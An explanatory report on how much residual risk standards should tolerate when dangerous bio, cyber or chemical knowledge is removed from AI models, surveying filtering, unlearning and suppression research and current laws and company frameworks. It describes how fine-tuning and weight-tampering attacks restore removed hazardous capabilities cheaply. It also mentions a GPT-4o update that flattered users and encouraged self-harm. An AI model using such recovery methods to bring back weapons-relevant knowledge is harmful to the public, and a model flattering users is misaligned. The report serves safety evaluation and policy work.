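# How Much Residual Risk to Accept When a Dangerous Capability Is Removed from an AI Model

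## What it means to remove a capability, and why some risk remains

Capability removal is any method meant to leave an AI model unable to do a dangerous thing, such as explain how to make a virus more contagious. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, absorb hazardous knowledge from their training text. The most common safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but this fails when users find wording that gets around the refusal. The hope is that after removal, a model will lack the knowledge to help even when it complies. But a removed capability can resurface, which means that it returns, by any route, to a stated level of performance. Anyone who writes a safety standard for these models has to decide how large a chance of resurfacing to tolerate.

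### Weights, fine-tuning and two kinds of release

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. To train a language model, a developer has it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a text and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the prediction. Beam, a model that the company Reflection AI released in November 2026, has 501.3 billion weights. Its main training text contained 23.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A fact about virology is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, so nobody can simply find it and delete it.

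Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a much smaller body of text. Businesses use it to adapt a general model to their own documents. An attacker can use the same procedure, with different documents, to restore a capability that the developer removed.

Whether an attacker gets that opportunity depends mostly on how the developer releases the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter users' requests and the model's answers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, copy them and retrain them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model on its servers, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and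 encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because no one can recall the copies. A determined user can also switch off any filters that a developer ships with open weights.

According to a count in the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models) in spring 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

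### Three kinds of removal

Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training data, so that the capability never forms. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built a two-stage filter. A program searched every document for terms from a list of biothreat vocabulary, and a small text classifier then judged those containing at least two. In the strictest version, they dropped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms, or 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training run. Developers of biological models, which train on genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, have also favoured data filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi),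 and those of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

Unlearning is further training of a finished model to erase particular knowledge or skills. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. The training minimises the sum of two penalties, one for the distance between the activations on hazardous text and a large random vector, which later parts of the model cannot use, and one for any change in the activations on harmless text.

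Suppression is training that stops a capability from showing while leaving much of it in the model's weights. A developer might train the model to reply "I don't know" to questions on a topic, or lower the probability it assigns to particular answers.

The three can also be combined. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of a training corpus. Then, after every fifty steps of ordinary training, they took one step in the opposite direction on a sample of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and the combination made medical knowledge harder to teach back than filtering alone did.

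Filtering is easy to tell from the other two, since it happens before the model has learned anything. Unlearning and suppression are much harder to tell apart: both usually start from a finished model, and both end in wrong or missing answers. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose a strict criterion. Take the full training data D and the part to be forgotten, F. Retrain from scratch on D without F, and call the result the retrained model. A method deserves the name unlearning only if

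distance(unlearned model, retrained model) ≤ τ

where the distance compares the two models' weights or their behaviour, allowing for the randomness of training, and τ is a small tolerance fixed in advance. The retrained model here is a reference model: a comparable model that never learned the capability, used as the standard of true absence. The comparison cuts both ways. A model that refuses every question on a topic fails it, because a model that had merely never read the material would still get some answers partly right.

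Much of what the literature calls unlearning does not meet this criterion, and Yoon and colleagues class RMU as obfuscation. RMU changes only three of the model's layers, and Li and colleagues, who developed it, themselves write that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The survey *SoK* (2025) explains that such shortcuts are common because true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters, which is expensive and can damage everything else the model does.

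The strict criterion is hard to apply when the target is a hazard, because it needs an exact list of the documents to forget, and "knowledge useful for chemical weapons" doesn't specify one. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a ban on help with bomb-making should cover only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry as well. Someone has to make that policy decision before any measurement can start. This report therefore uses "unlearning" in its looser sense, to mean a method that aims at erasure. Whether a particular attempt erased anything has to be determined from evidence.

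### The WMDP benchmark

Most of that evidence rests on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so blind guessing scores 25 per cent. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls. The test is called a proxy because the remaining questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous knowledge itself.

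The assumption is that a model that fails on the neighbouring knowledge will also fail on the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues could check this for biology because they had withheld 122 questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after RMU. This is decent support for the proxy, though it comes from one small model and one removal method.

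They also say that a low score is more informative than a high one. A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to put that knowledge together in the right order.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's biology questions cover facts, while real assistance with a weapon might depend on interpreting images or on working through a long task with software tools. Some of the score does not even reflect factual knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent on the biology questions. When they discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, 868 of the 1,273 were left. WMDP also tests only what a model can recall unaided. In a separate trial, O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a relevant scientific abstract,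 and the models then answered biothreat questions well. Web search may therefore restore much of what filtering removed, although a person with the same search tool could find the material without the model.

Newer tests close part of the gap. For biology, Reflection AI tested Beam on practical virology problems, where it scored 52 per cent and human experts scored 21.1 per cent, and on exercises in which it used software to design DNA fragments. The company cautions that neither result establishes what would happen in a laboratory.

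### Why a low score does not show that the capability is gone

An ordinary test records how a model answers one set of questions, asked in one way, with its weights as they stand. It can therefore miss a capability that further training would restore, as the original RMU experiments show. RMU cut the biology score of Yi, a 34-billion-parameter model, from 75.3 per cent to 30.7, not far above guessing. Li and colleagues then checked whether the model still held the knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the right option off its internal activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for strings of text that would force an answer out, which worked on the original model in under 50 steps but still produced gibberish from the treated one after 2,500. Neither method found much sign of the knowledge. But when they applied RMU to another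 model, Mistral-7B, and fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text, its score on the cyber questions recovered.

Li and colleagues did not consider this a failure, and for their intended use they were right. They designed RMU for models that stay on a company's servers, where the company can apply it as the last step before giving users access. For models with open weights, the same result means that RMU does not work. Whether RMU is adequate depends on what the attacker can do, even though the test score is the same in both cases.

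The knowledge can sometimes be recovered without retraining. Yoon and colleagues collect cases in which a paraphrase, a translation into another language or routine compression of the weights was enough. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) tested twelve unlearning methods for image classifiers. For most of the methods, they restored most of what had supposedly been deleted by adjusting internal features while the model ran. Image classifiers are far simpler than language models, so the proportion may be different for language models. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that a language model's failure to answer does not imply that the knowledge has been deleted, and it describes true forgetting as an open problem.

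Data filtering is harder to reverse because it leaves less in the weights to recover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* rates it as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. The capability can still resurface, because filters miss documents and a model that never learned a subject can learn it later. Casper and colleagues state that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can only make the job onerous. How much computing, data, skill and time the attacker needs varies.

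### Residual risk, and two ways of living with it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has applied its safeguards. US policy already takes this risk into account. Under the definition used by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a model with dangerous abilities counts as "dual-use" even if it has technical safeguards meant to prevent users from accessing those abilities.

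A regulator may leave a residual risk alone for two different reasons. The risk may be below the de minimis level, meaning it is so small that the regulator treats it as needing no action. Or it may be an acceptable risk, one judged worth bearing after weighing its benefits and drawbacks, even if it is far above the de minimis level. Driving to the supermarket carries a real chance of a serious crash, which is acceptable because the trip is worth it but would not be if the shop were shut. The chance that a meteorite will hit the car is de minimis, so the driver ignores it whether or not the shop is open.

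The distinction between acceptable and negligible risk matters here because removing a dangerous capability can also remove useful knowledge. RMU cut Zephyr's score on an ordinary virology exam from 52.4 per cent to 25.9 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, and a virologist using the model would notice the loss. Li and colleagues did not attempt unlearning for chemistry because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability. They were judging whether the risk was acceptable, without claiming that it was negligible. A standard that treated the two as the same would let a developer defend a large risk by calling it negligible.

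### The rule as a sentence with blanks

A standard that tolerates some chance of resurfacing has to fix several things at once, and one sentence can hold them:

> "the chance that [event] happens, under [conditions], within [period], shall be no more than [number], shown by [test], or else [action]."

The number gets the most attention, and regulators in other fields favour one in a million, but it has no meaning until the other blanks are filled in. The event might be a return to a given WMDP score, or the first time someone gets real help with a weapon, which is much rarer. Glarou and Jaggi chose a third option, the point at which a retrained model predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The conditions are who is trying and what access they have, and Li and colleagues' results show that changing these alone can turn a pass into a failure. The period is short for a model that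 a company will replace next year, but has no natural end for weights that anyone can keep. WMDP could serve as the test, but only together with some attempt to bring the capability back.

If a company finds that a model exceeds its limit, it can withdraw the model from its servers the same day. But once the company has published the weights, other people have copies, so any action meant to prevent the harm has to come before publication.

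## How easily removed capabilities come back

Researchers measure how easily a removed capability comes back by training the treated model further on material about the removed subject, testing it at intervals, and recording how much training it needs to reach a chosen score. The target is usually the score of an otherwise identical model that kept the capability. Some researchers count the training in tokens and others in steps, where a step is one update to the model's weights after it processes a batch of text. Batch sizes differ between experiments, so step counts are only roughly comparable. A few studies also estimate the price of the computing.

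### Unlearning after training

In 2024 several research groups found that very light retraining could undo unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested how general this weakness was. They applied eight unlearning methods to Meta's open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran eleven attacks on the resulting models. Five attacks used only the wording of the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model's weights or activations.

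Before unlearning, the model scored 70 per cent on the WMDP biology questions. The best version from each of the eight unlearning methods scored between 24 and 32 per cent, close to guessing. Prompt attacks raised none of them above 39 per cent, but tampering brought seven of the eight back to between 57 and 71 per cent. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the unlearning. A tester who tried only prompts would have put the worst case for RMU, one of the eight methods, at 34 per cent, when the true figure was at least 57.

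The eighth method, TAR, trains a model against simulated tampering, and the model's score rose only to 36 per cent. But TAR had also damaged the model so badly that it could barely write fluent text and scored about as low as possible on a test of conversation.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found the same pattern in a larger set of methods. They gave eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B an equal, modest amount of retraining and measured how much accuracy returned on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. RMU regained 27 percentage points, and a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30. Three other methods regained about one point or less, which looks like resistance. However, those three had also cut accuracy on neighbouring subjects, such as college biology and computer security, by more than half. Their perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia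 text, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next, had gone up at least a hundredfold. Little came back because the models no longer worked. (Three more methods regained nothing because they had barely changed the model in the first place.)

A low score after retraining is evidence that a removal method works only if the model can still do other things. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with predicting resistance to retraining from how far unlearning has moved the weights. The predictor gave its highest scores to models they had deliberately ruined with random noise.

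A capability can also resurface when nobody is trying to restore it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless text that contains none of it. A business that customises an unlearned model might therefore undo the unlearning without noticing.

### What the newer unlearning methods achieve

When a score rises after retraining, the training may have uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights, or it may have taught that knowledge again from scratch. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used a test that distinguishes the two. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 80 per cent of them and tested it on the other 20 per cent. The two parts overlapped as little as possible, so any recovery on the facts left out of retraining had to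 come mostly from knowledge still in the weights.

With RMU a lot was still there. On the WMDP biology questions, the score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 64.0 to 26.7 per cent and then rose to 49.8 after retraining. Xiao and colleagues explain this by looking at the directions in which a model's activations vary as it reads the material to be forgotten. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and ordinary unlearning mainly changes those. Retraining then restores them first. In their simplified theory, the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction *k* is

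recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. A direction with a hundred times the variance recovers a hundred times faster. Taken alone, the formula implies that every direction recovers eventually. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that along the minor directions the attacker's training signal averages out, so that recovery there may never be complete.

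Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions before calculating the unlearning penalty, so training has to act on the minor ones. They tested it alone and together with CIR, a 2025 technique that applies a similar idea at a different point in training. The table compares their biology results with some of those from Che and colleagues. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam used to check general ability.

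| Study and method | Biology score before unlearning | After unlearning | After tampering or retraining | MMLU before → after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues, RMU | 70 | 26 | 57 | 64 → 59 |
| Che and colleagues, ELM | 70 | 24 | 71 | 64 → 59 |
| Che and colleagues, TAR | 70 | 28 | 36 | 64 → 54 |
| Xiao and colleagues, RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 65.1 → 45.5 |
| Xiao and colleagues, MLP Breaking with CIR | 64.0 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 65.1 → 64.8 |
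| Xiao and colleagues, MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 65.1 → 64.5 |

The methods in the last two rows are a real advance on RMU because they keep the biology score near chance after retraining and preserve almost all of the model's general ability. Most of the gain comes from CIR. Adding MCU lowers the score after retraining by about three more points on biology and nearly six on cybersecurity, from 37.2 to 31.6 per cent. MCU helped much less without CIR, as the biology score for RMU with MCU still rose back to 48.7 per cent.

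Chen and colleagues instead set to zero the weights that matter more for the subject being removed than for everything else. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this cut the cybersecurity score from 58.3 to 42.9 per cent, and retraining on harmless data left it at 41.7. In the same test, the score of a model treated with RMU rose from 47.9 to 55.2. But zeroing the weights also cut the model's MMLU score from 78.8 to 66.8 per cent, and even before any attack the model kept more than half of its original margin over guessing on the cybersecurity questions.

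*RepSelect* (2026) reports less recovery than five older methods across five datasets and three models, taking the worst result over ten passes of retraining.

These tests mostly measure whether hidden knowledge re-emerges. An attacker who has the forgotten material can also teach it to the model again, and the newer methods look weaker against this attack. *BLADE* (2026) describes an unlearning method that beat its rivals on ordinary tests, but both it and its closest competitor did worse after one pass of training on the forgotten material. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slowed relearning more than older methods did, though it still fell short of a model retrained without the material.

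The inventors of these methods reported almost all of these gains themselves, and outside testing has shrunk such claims before. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have often reported that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have found that the best defences last several hundred. The paper's own tests covered training to refuse harmful requests, not the removal of knowledge. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models and could undo the safeguards of every one.

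### Data filtering

The best-known evidence that filtering holds up better than unlearning comes from O'Brien and colleagues. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with the biothreat filter and some without, then retrained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related scientific text over about 10,000 steps. They report that filtering withstood this retraining more than ten times as well as the best safeguards applied after training.

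When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on harmless text from Wikipedia, the biothreat scores did not change either. Circuit breaking, which is applied after training and scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, quickly failed in the same test.

Circuit breaking helped with the filtered models' main weakness, their ability to use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A filtered model with circuit breaking could no longer answer questions from a scientific abstract. But when O'Brien and colleagues both retrained the models and supplied the abstract, every defence failed, alone or in combination.

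Other experiments suggest that the advantage of filtering depends heavily on how the developer filters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared dropping whole documents with blanking out individual medical words and phrases. At the largest size, blanking out words and phrases left a model that predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one-thirtieth for dropping whole documents.

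Those factors describe how much the model lost, but the factors for the effort of restoring it were much smaller. To match the unfiltered model on medical text, the finely filtered model needed 13 times as many retraining tokens as a model treated with RMU. The model filtered by document needed only 1.5 times as many, well short of the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for a document filter. The subject may explain the difference, since medicine appears all over the web and a document filter leaves a lot of it behind. The different measures of recovery may also explain it. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions, while Rathi and Radford tested how well they predicted medical papers, and a model may pick up the style and vocabulary of such papers well before it learns the facts.

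Glarou and Jaggi used the same endpoint and found that even less retraining was needed. A model of about one billion parameters, with training data filtered by document, matched its unfiltered counterpart after retraining on 0.10 million tokens of medical papers. Adding RMU to the filter raised this to 0.15 million, and filtering by word and phrase took 0.23 million. Their own combination of filtering with suppression during training took 2.09 million, about twenty times as much as document filtering alone. That was the largest relative gain in their comparison, but 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010 per cent of the tokens in the model's original training. The capability came back under every method they tested, within the amount of retraining they allowed.

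### The price of restoring a protein model

The most careful estimate of the effort needed to restore a removed capability comes from a different kind of model, the protein language model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to fill in missing ones from the rest of the chain. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. Their strictest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives from the training data.

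Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, especially the larger models, but hardly changed their ability to predict missing amino acids in other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on viral sequences and checked every few hundred steps whether they had caught up with unfiltered models of the same size. Full recovery on the basic prediction task took less than 0.04 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations) at 35 million parameters, 0.29 to 0.44 at 150 million, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. For the 3-billion-parameter models, that amounts to 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, at a cost they estimate at $47 to $79.

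The figures above are for a group of proteins from viruses that infect bacteria and from unclassified viruses. At 650 million parameters, restoring the capability for proteins from the pathogens of greatest concern took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, less than half as much compute. For influenza A proteins, the capability had returned by the first check.

Training on permitted data also restored part of the lost ability. After fine-tuning only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, the 3-billion-parameter filtered model made up 63 per cent of its original shortfall in predicting the effects of viral mutations, though it still performed worse than an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning. This limits how far one can generalise from the Wikipedia test, in which harmless text restored nothing, because non-viral proteins have much more in common with viral ones than Wikipedia articles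 have with bioweapons.

### How the best resistance on record can cost $50 to undo

The four retraining runs by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that a single run would need close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 an hour, and say that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. They read the 10,000 steps as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues describe them as a span over which their models resisted.

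Both descriptions are compatible with a cost of $50, because resistance is measured relative to other safeguards and the dollar figure is not. Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with the 16 that undid unlearning, or the several hundred that other defences survive at best. But each step costs only about half a cent, so even a tenfold improvement leaves the total cost small. The retraining also used only 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion used in the original training.

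An engineer choosing between safeguards should look at the ratio of their recovery costs, and filtering does better on that measure. A regulator who wants to know which attackers a safeguard would stop needs the absolute cost, because hardly anyone who could afford $5 would be put off by $50. A rule that set a minimum recovery cost would also have to use the absolute figure.

### What the cost figures leave out

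The $50 covers only computing. Maiwald and colleagues state that their estimates exclude the cost of finding and preparing the data. They consider this reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public, but say it may not be for other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues retrained on a collection of papers that other researchers had already assembled. An attacker without such a collection would have to judge which papers matter, which requires some of the expertise the attacker is presumed to lack.

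Data could be a bigger obstacle to restoring a removed capability than computing power. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, its performance fell mainly on those families. The model could not infer the missing proteins from the ones it was trained on. They find this encouraging for controlling access to the most sensitive sequences, since an attacker without the data for a family would have little to retrain on.

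The published costs also leave out the skill required. Maiwald and colleagues note that some of the people a safeguard is meant to stop may not know how to fine-tune a language model. The published costs also cover only the run that worked. Glarou and Jaggi, and Rathi and Radford, report the cost at the training settings that recovered the capability fastest, and finding those settings takes more runs. Hossain and colleagues allowed 40 trials for each pairing of a model with an attack. Forty runs at $50 each would cost $2,000, which many individuals could still afford.

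It is harder to estimate how much harm the recovered knowledge could cause. Recovery in these experiments means only that a model has caught up with its unfiltered counterpart, which may not be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model once it reached 50 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, so the $50 restores only a mediocre knowledge of biology. The same procedure applied to a much stronger model would restore more worrying knowledge. The connection to harm is even less clear for protein models, because Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet links these models' scores to biological risk.

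These omissions make the true cost of causing harm higher than the published figures. But computing could cost an attacker less than those figures suggest, because Maiwald and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, full retraining on the removed sequences. They think cheaper attacks may exist, such as editing the weights directly or supplying the missing information while the model runs. A successful recovery therefore puts an upper limit on what an attacker would have to spend on computing to reach that score, but a failed attempt does not establish a minimum.

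### Whether larger models are harder to restore

In protein models, the computing needed to recover a removed capability rose steeply with model size. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Part of the rise occurs because a larger model needs more computing for every token it processes. Their 3-billion-parameter model used 4.1 times as much per token as their 650-million-parameter model, so recovery would take more computing in the larger model even if both needed the same number of tokens.

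Researchers disagree about whether recovery also becomes harder for larger models relative to their original training. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less retraining as a share of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found that this share grows with model size, and say that their result contradicts the earlier one. They had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens because larger models learn more from each example. The larger models did recover faster per training step, but filtering had also left them further behind, by enough to outweigh the faster learning.

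Each team measured retraining as a share of the model's original training, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much original training the models had. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training text, as is usual, so a fixed amount of retraining is a smaller share for a larger model. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model 315 billion tokens, so their share can only grow if the amount of retraining does. Glarou and Jaggi also gave larger models more text, and their measurements show how much this matters. The shares in the table are calculated from their figure of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

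| Parameters | Filtering alone: tokens to recover | Share of original training | Filtering with suppression: tokens to recover | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.0058% | 0.39 million | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.0027% | 0.47 million | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.0012% | 1.58 million | 0.015% |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 2.09 million | 0.010% |

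With filtering alone, the number of tokens needed hardly changes with model size, so the share falls by more than 90 per cent. With suppression added, the number rises about fivefold, but the share still does not rise because the original training grows ninefold. Glarou and Jaggi call the fivefold rise favourable scaling, which is fair if scaling is measured in tokens. They used a weaker suppression setting for the largest model, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

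The results still disagree somewhat after this correction. The protein models needed more retraining tokens as they grew, at least between 150 million and 650 million parameters, whereas the medical models filtered by document did not. The protein evidence is less clear between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, because Maiwald and colleagues checked the largest model only four times, and its range overlaps with the smaller model's once the extra computing per token is taken out. They also trained only one model of each kind at each size. The protein and medical results may differ because proteins are unlike prose, or because viral proteins are labeled in a database while medical facts are scattered through ordinary web pages.

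Whether the number of retraining tokens grows with scale matters for the models that companies now release. The largest filtered model in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, while Reflection AI's Beam has 501.3 billion and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. If Reflection AI had filtered Beam's training text as O'Brien and colleagues filtered theirs, an attacker would need the same 305 million retraining tokens, assuming that number does not depend on size. If the number is instead a constant share of the original training tokens, the attacker would need about 13 billion, or 43 times as many.

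## What AI laws and company policies now say about tolerable risk

Most rules on dangerous AI capabilities come from the companies that build the models. Since 2023 the larger companies have published safety frameworks, which set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for such abilities, proposed the idea, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve examples. Legislators then built on these frameworks, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists among the foundations of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

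A law or company policy can set one number for the risk that requires a company to act, such as a model that could help kill more than 50 people, and another for how much risk may remain afterwards. Critics complain that existing rules quantify the first but require only that the remaining risk be "acceptable". They are mostly right, with a few partial exceptions.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) governs the company's decisions about its models, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers the company's duties under Californian and European law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports the harm figures in the newer document. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from September 2025. In Europe, a developer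 can sign a Code of Practice to show that it complies with the AI Act. The table separates each text's trigger from its standard for the remaining risk.

| Text | What triggers action | Standard for the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The developer explains how it judges its safeguards adequate |
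| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No release if the risk of such harm is "unreasonable" |
| EU Code of Practice | Levels of capability that the developer defines | The developer sets and justifies its own criteria, with a safety margin |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Abilities described in words, such as significantly helping a science graduate to make a biological weapon | A "strong argument" that people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe |
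| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in one incident | A separate decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Critical levels of capability | A reasoned case that the company has made the risk manageable |

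### What the laws require

The figures in the middle column set how severe an event must be, such as 50 deaths, but none of them limits its probability. SB 53 uses the words "foreseeable and material" instead of a probability, and a lawyer could apply them to a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. The severity thresholds also differ widely. An attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under Californian law but would fall well short of severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

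Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and follow it, but it chooses its own standard of adequacy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Companies therefore have an incentive to promise "appropriate" safeguards rather than a specific level of residual risk, because a specific level would be easier for the state to enforce.

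New York came closer to setting a legal limit on residual risk. The legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though it gave no numerical threshold for "unreasonable". Governor Kathy Hochul approved the law in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to model it more closely on California's.

Under the EU's approach, a developer that signs the Code defines tiers of capability for each risk, decides which are acceptable and justifies its decision. METR (2025) published a template in August for companies writing a framework of this kind, with a separate heading for "risk acceptance determination". When METR (2025) revised the template in November, it added that it did not believe the document reduced risks to acceptable levels. The warning suggests that a company could fill in the headings without reducing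 its risks to acceptable levels. The template may also not fully comply with the Code.

Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires that the residual risk of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, "is judged to be acceptable" (quoted in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). The article does not define an acceptable level of risk, and it does not cover general-purpose models as such.

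The White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, does not yet have its minimum standards for internal controls. They are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

### How companies describe the risk that remains

Companies were already describing residual risk in qualitative terms before these laws existed. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", but no one defined "adequately".

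OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" has the same problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The question became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A few weeks earlier, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI has also proposed industry-wide rules that would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026)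 notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the check.

Anthropic's standard for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons has most of the parts of a proper limit. It defines the event (catastrophic harm by individuals or fairly small teams), the conditions (they use the company's products or steal the model's weights), and the test (a strong argument). But it sets no time period and uses the word "significantly" instead of a number.

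The standard also lacks a firm consequence for failing to meet it. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and to pause development if it could not. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic turned the standard into a recommendation for the whole industry. It argues that if one company stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay a model only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, which must cover the risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

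The first of these, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated new kinds of these weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic argued that its work passes a societal cost-benefit test. So the company treats at least the risk from known weapons as above de minimis, and defends it as acceptable.

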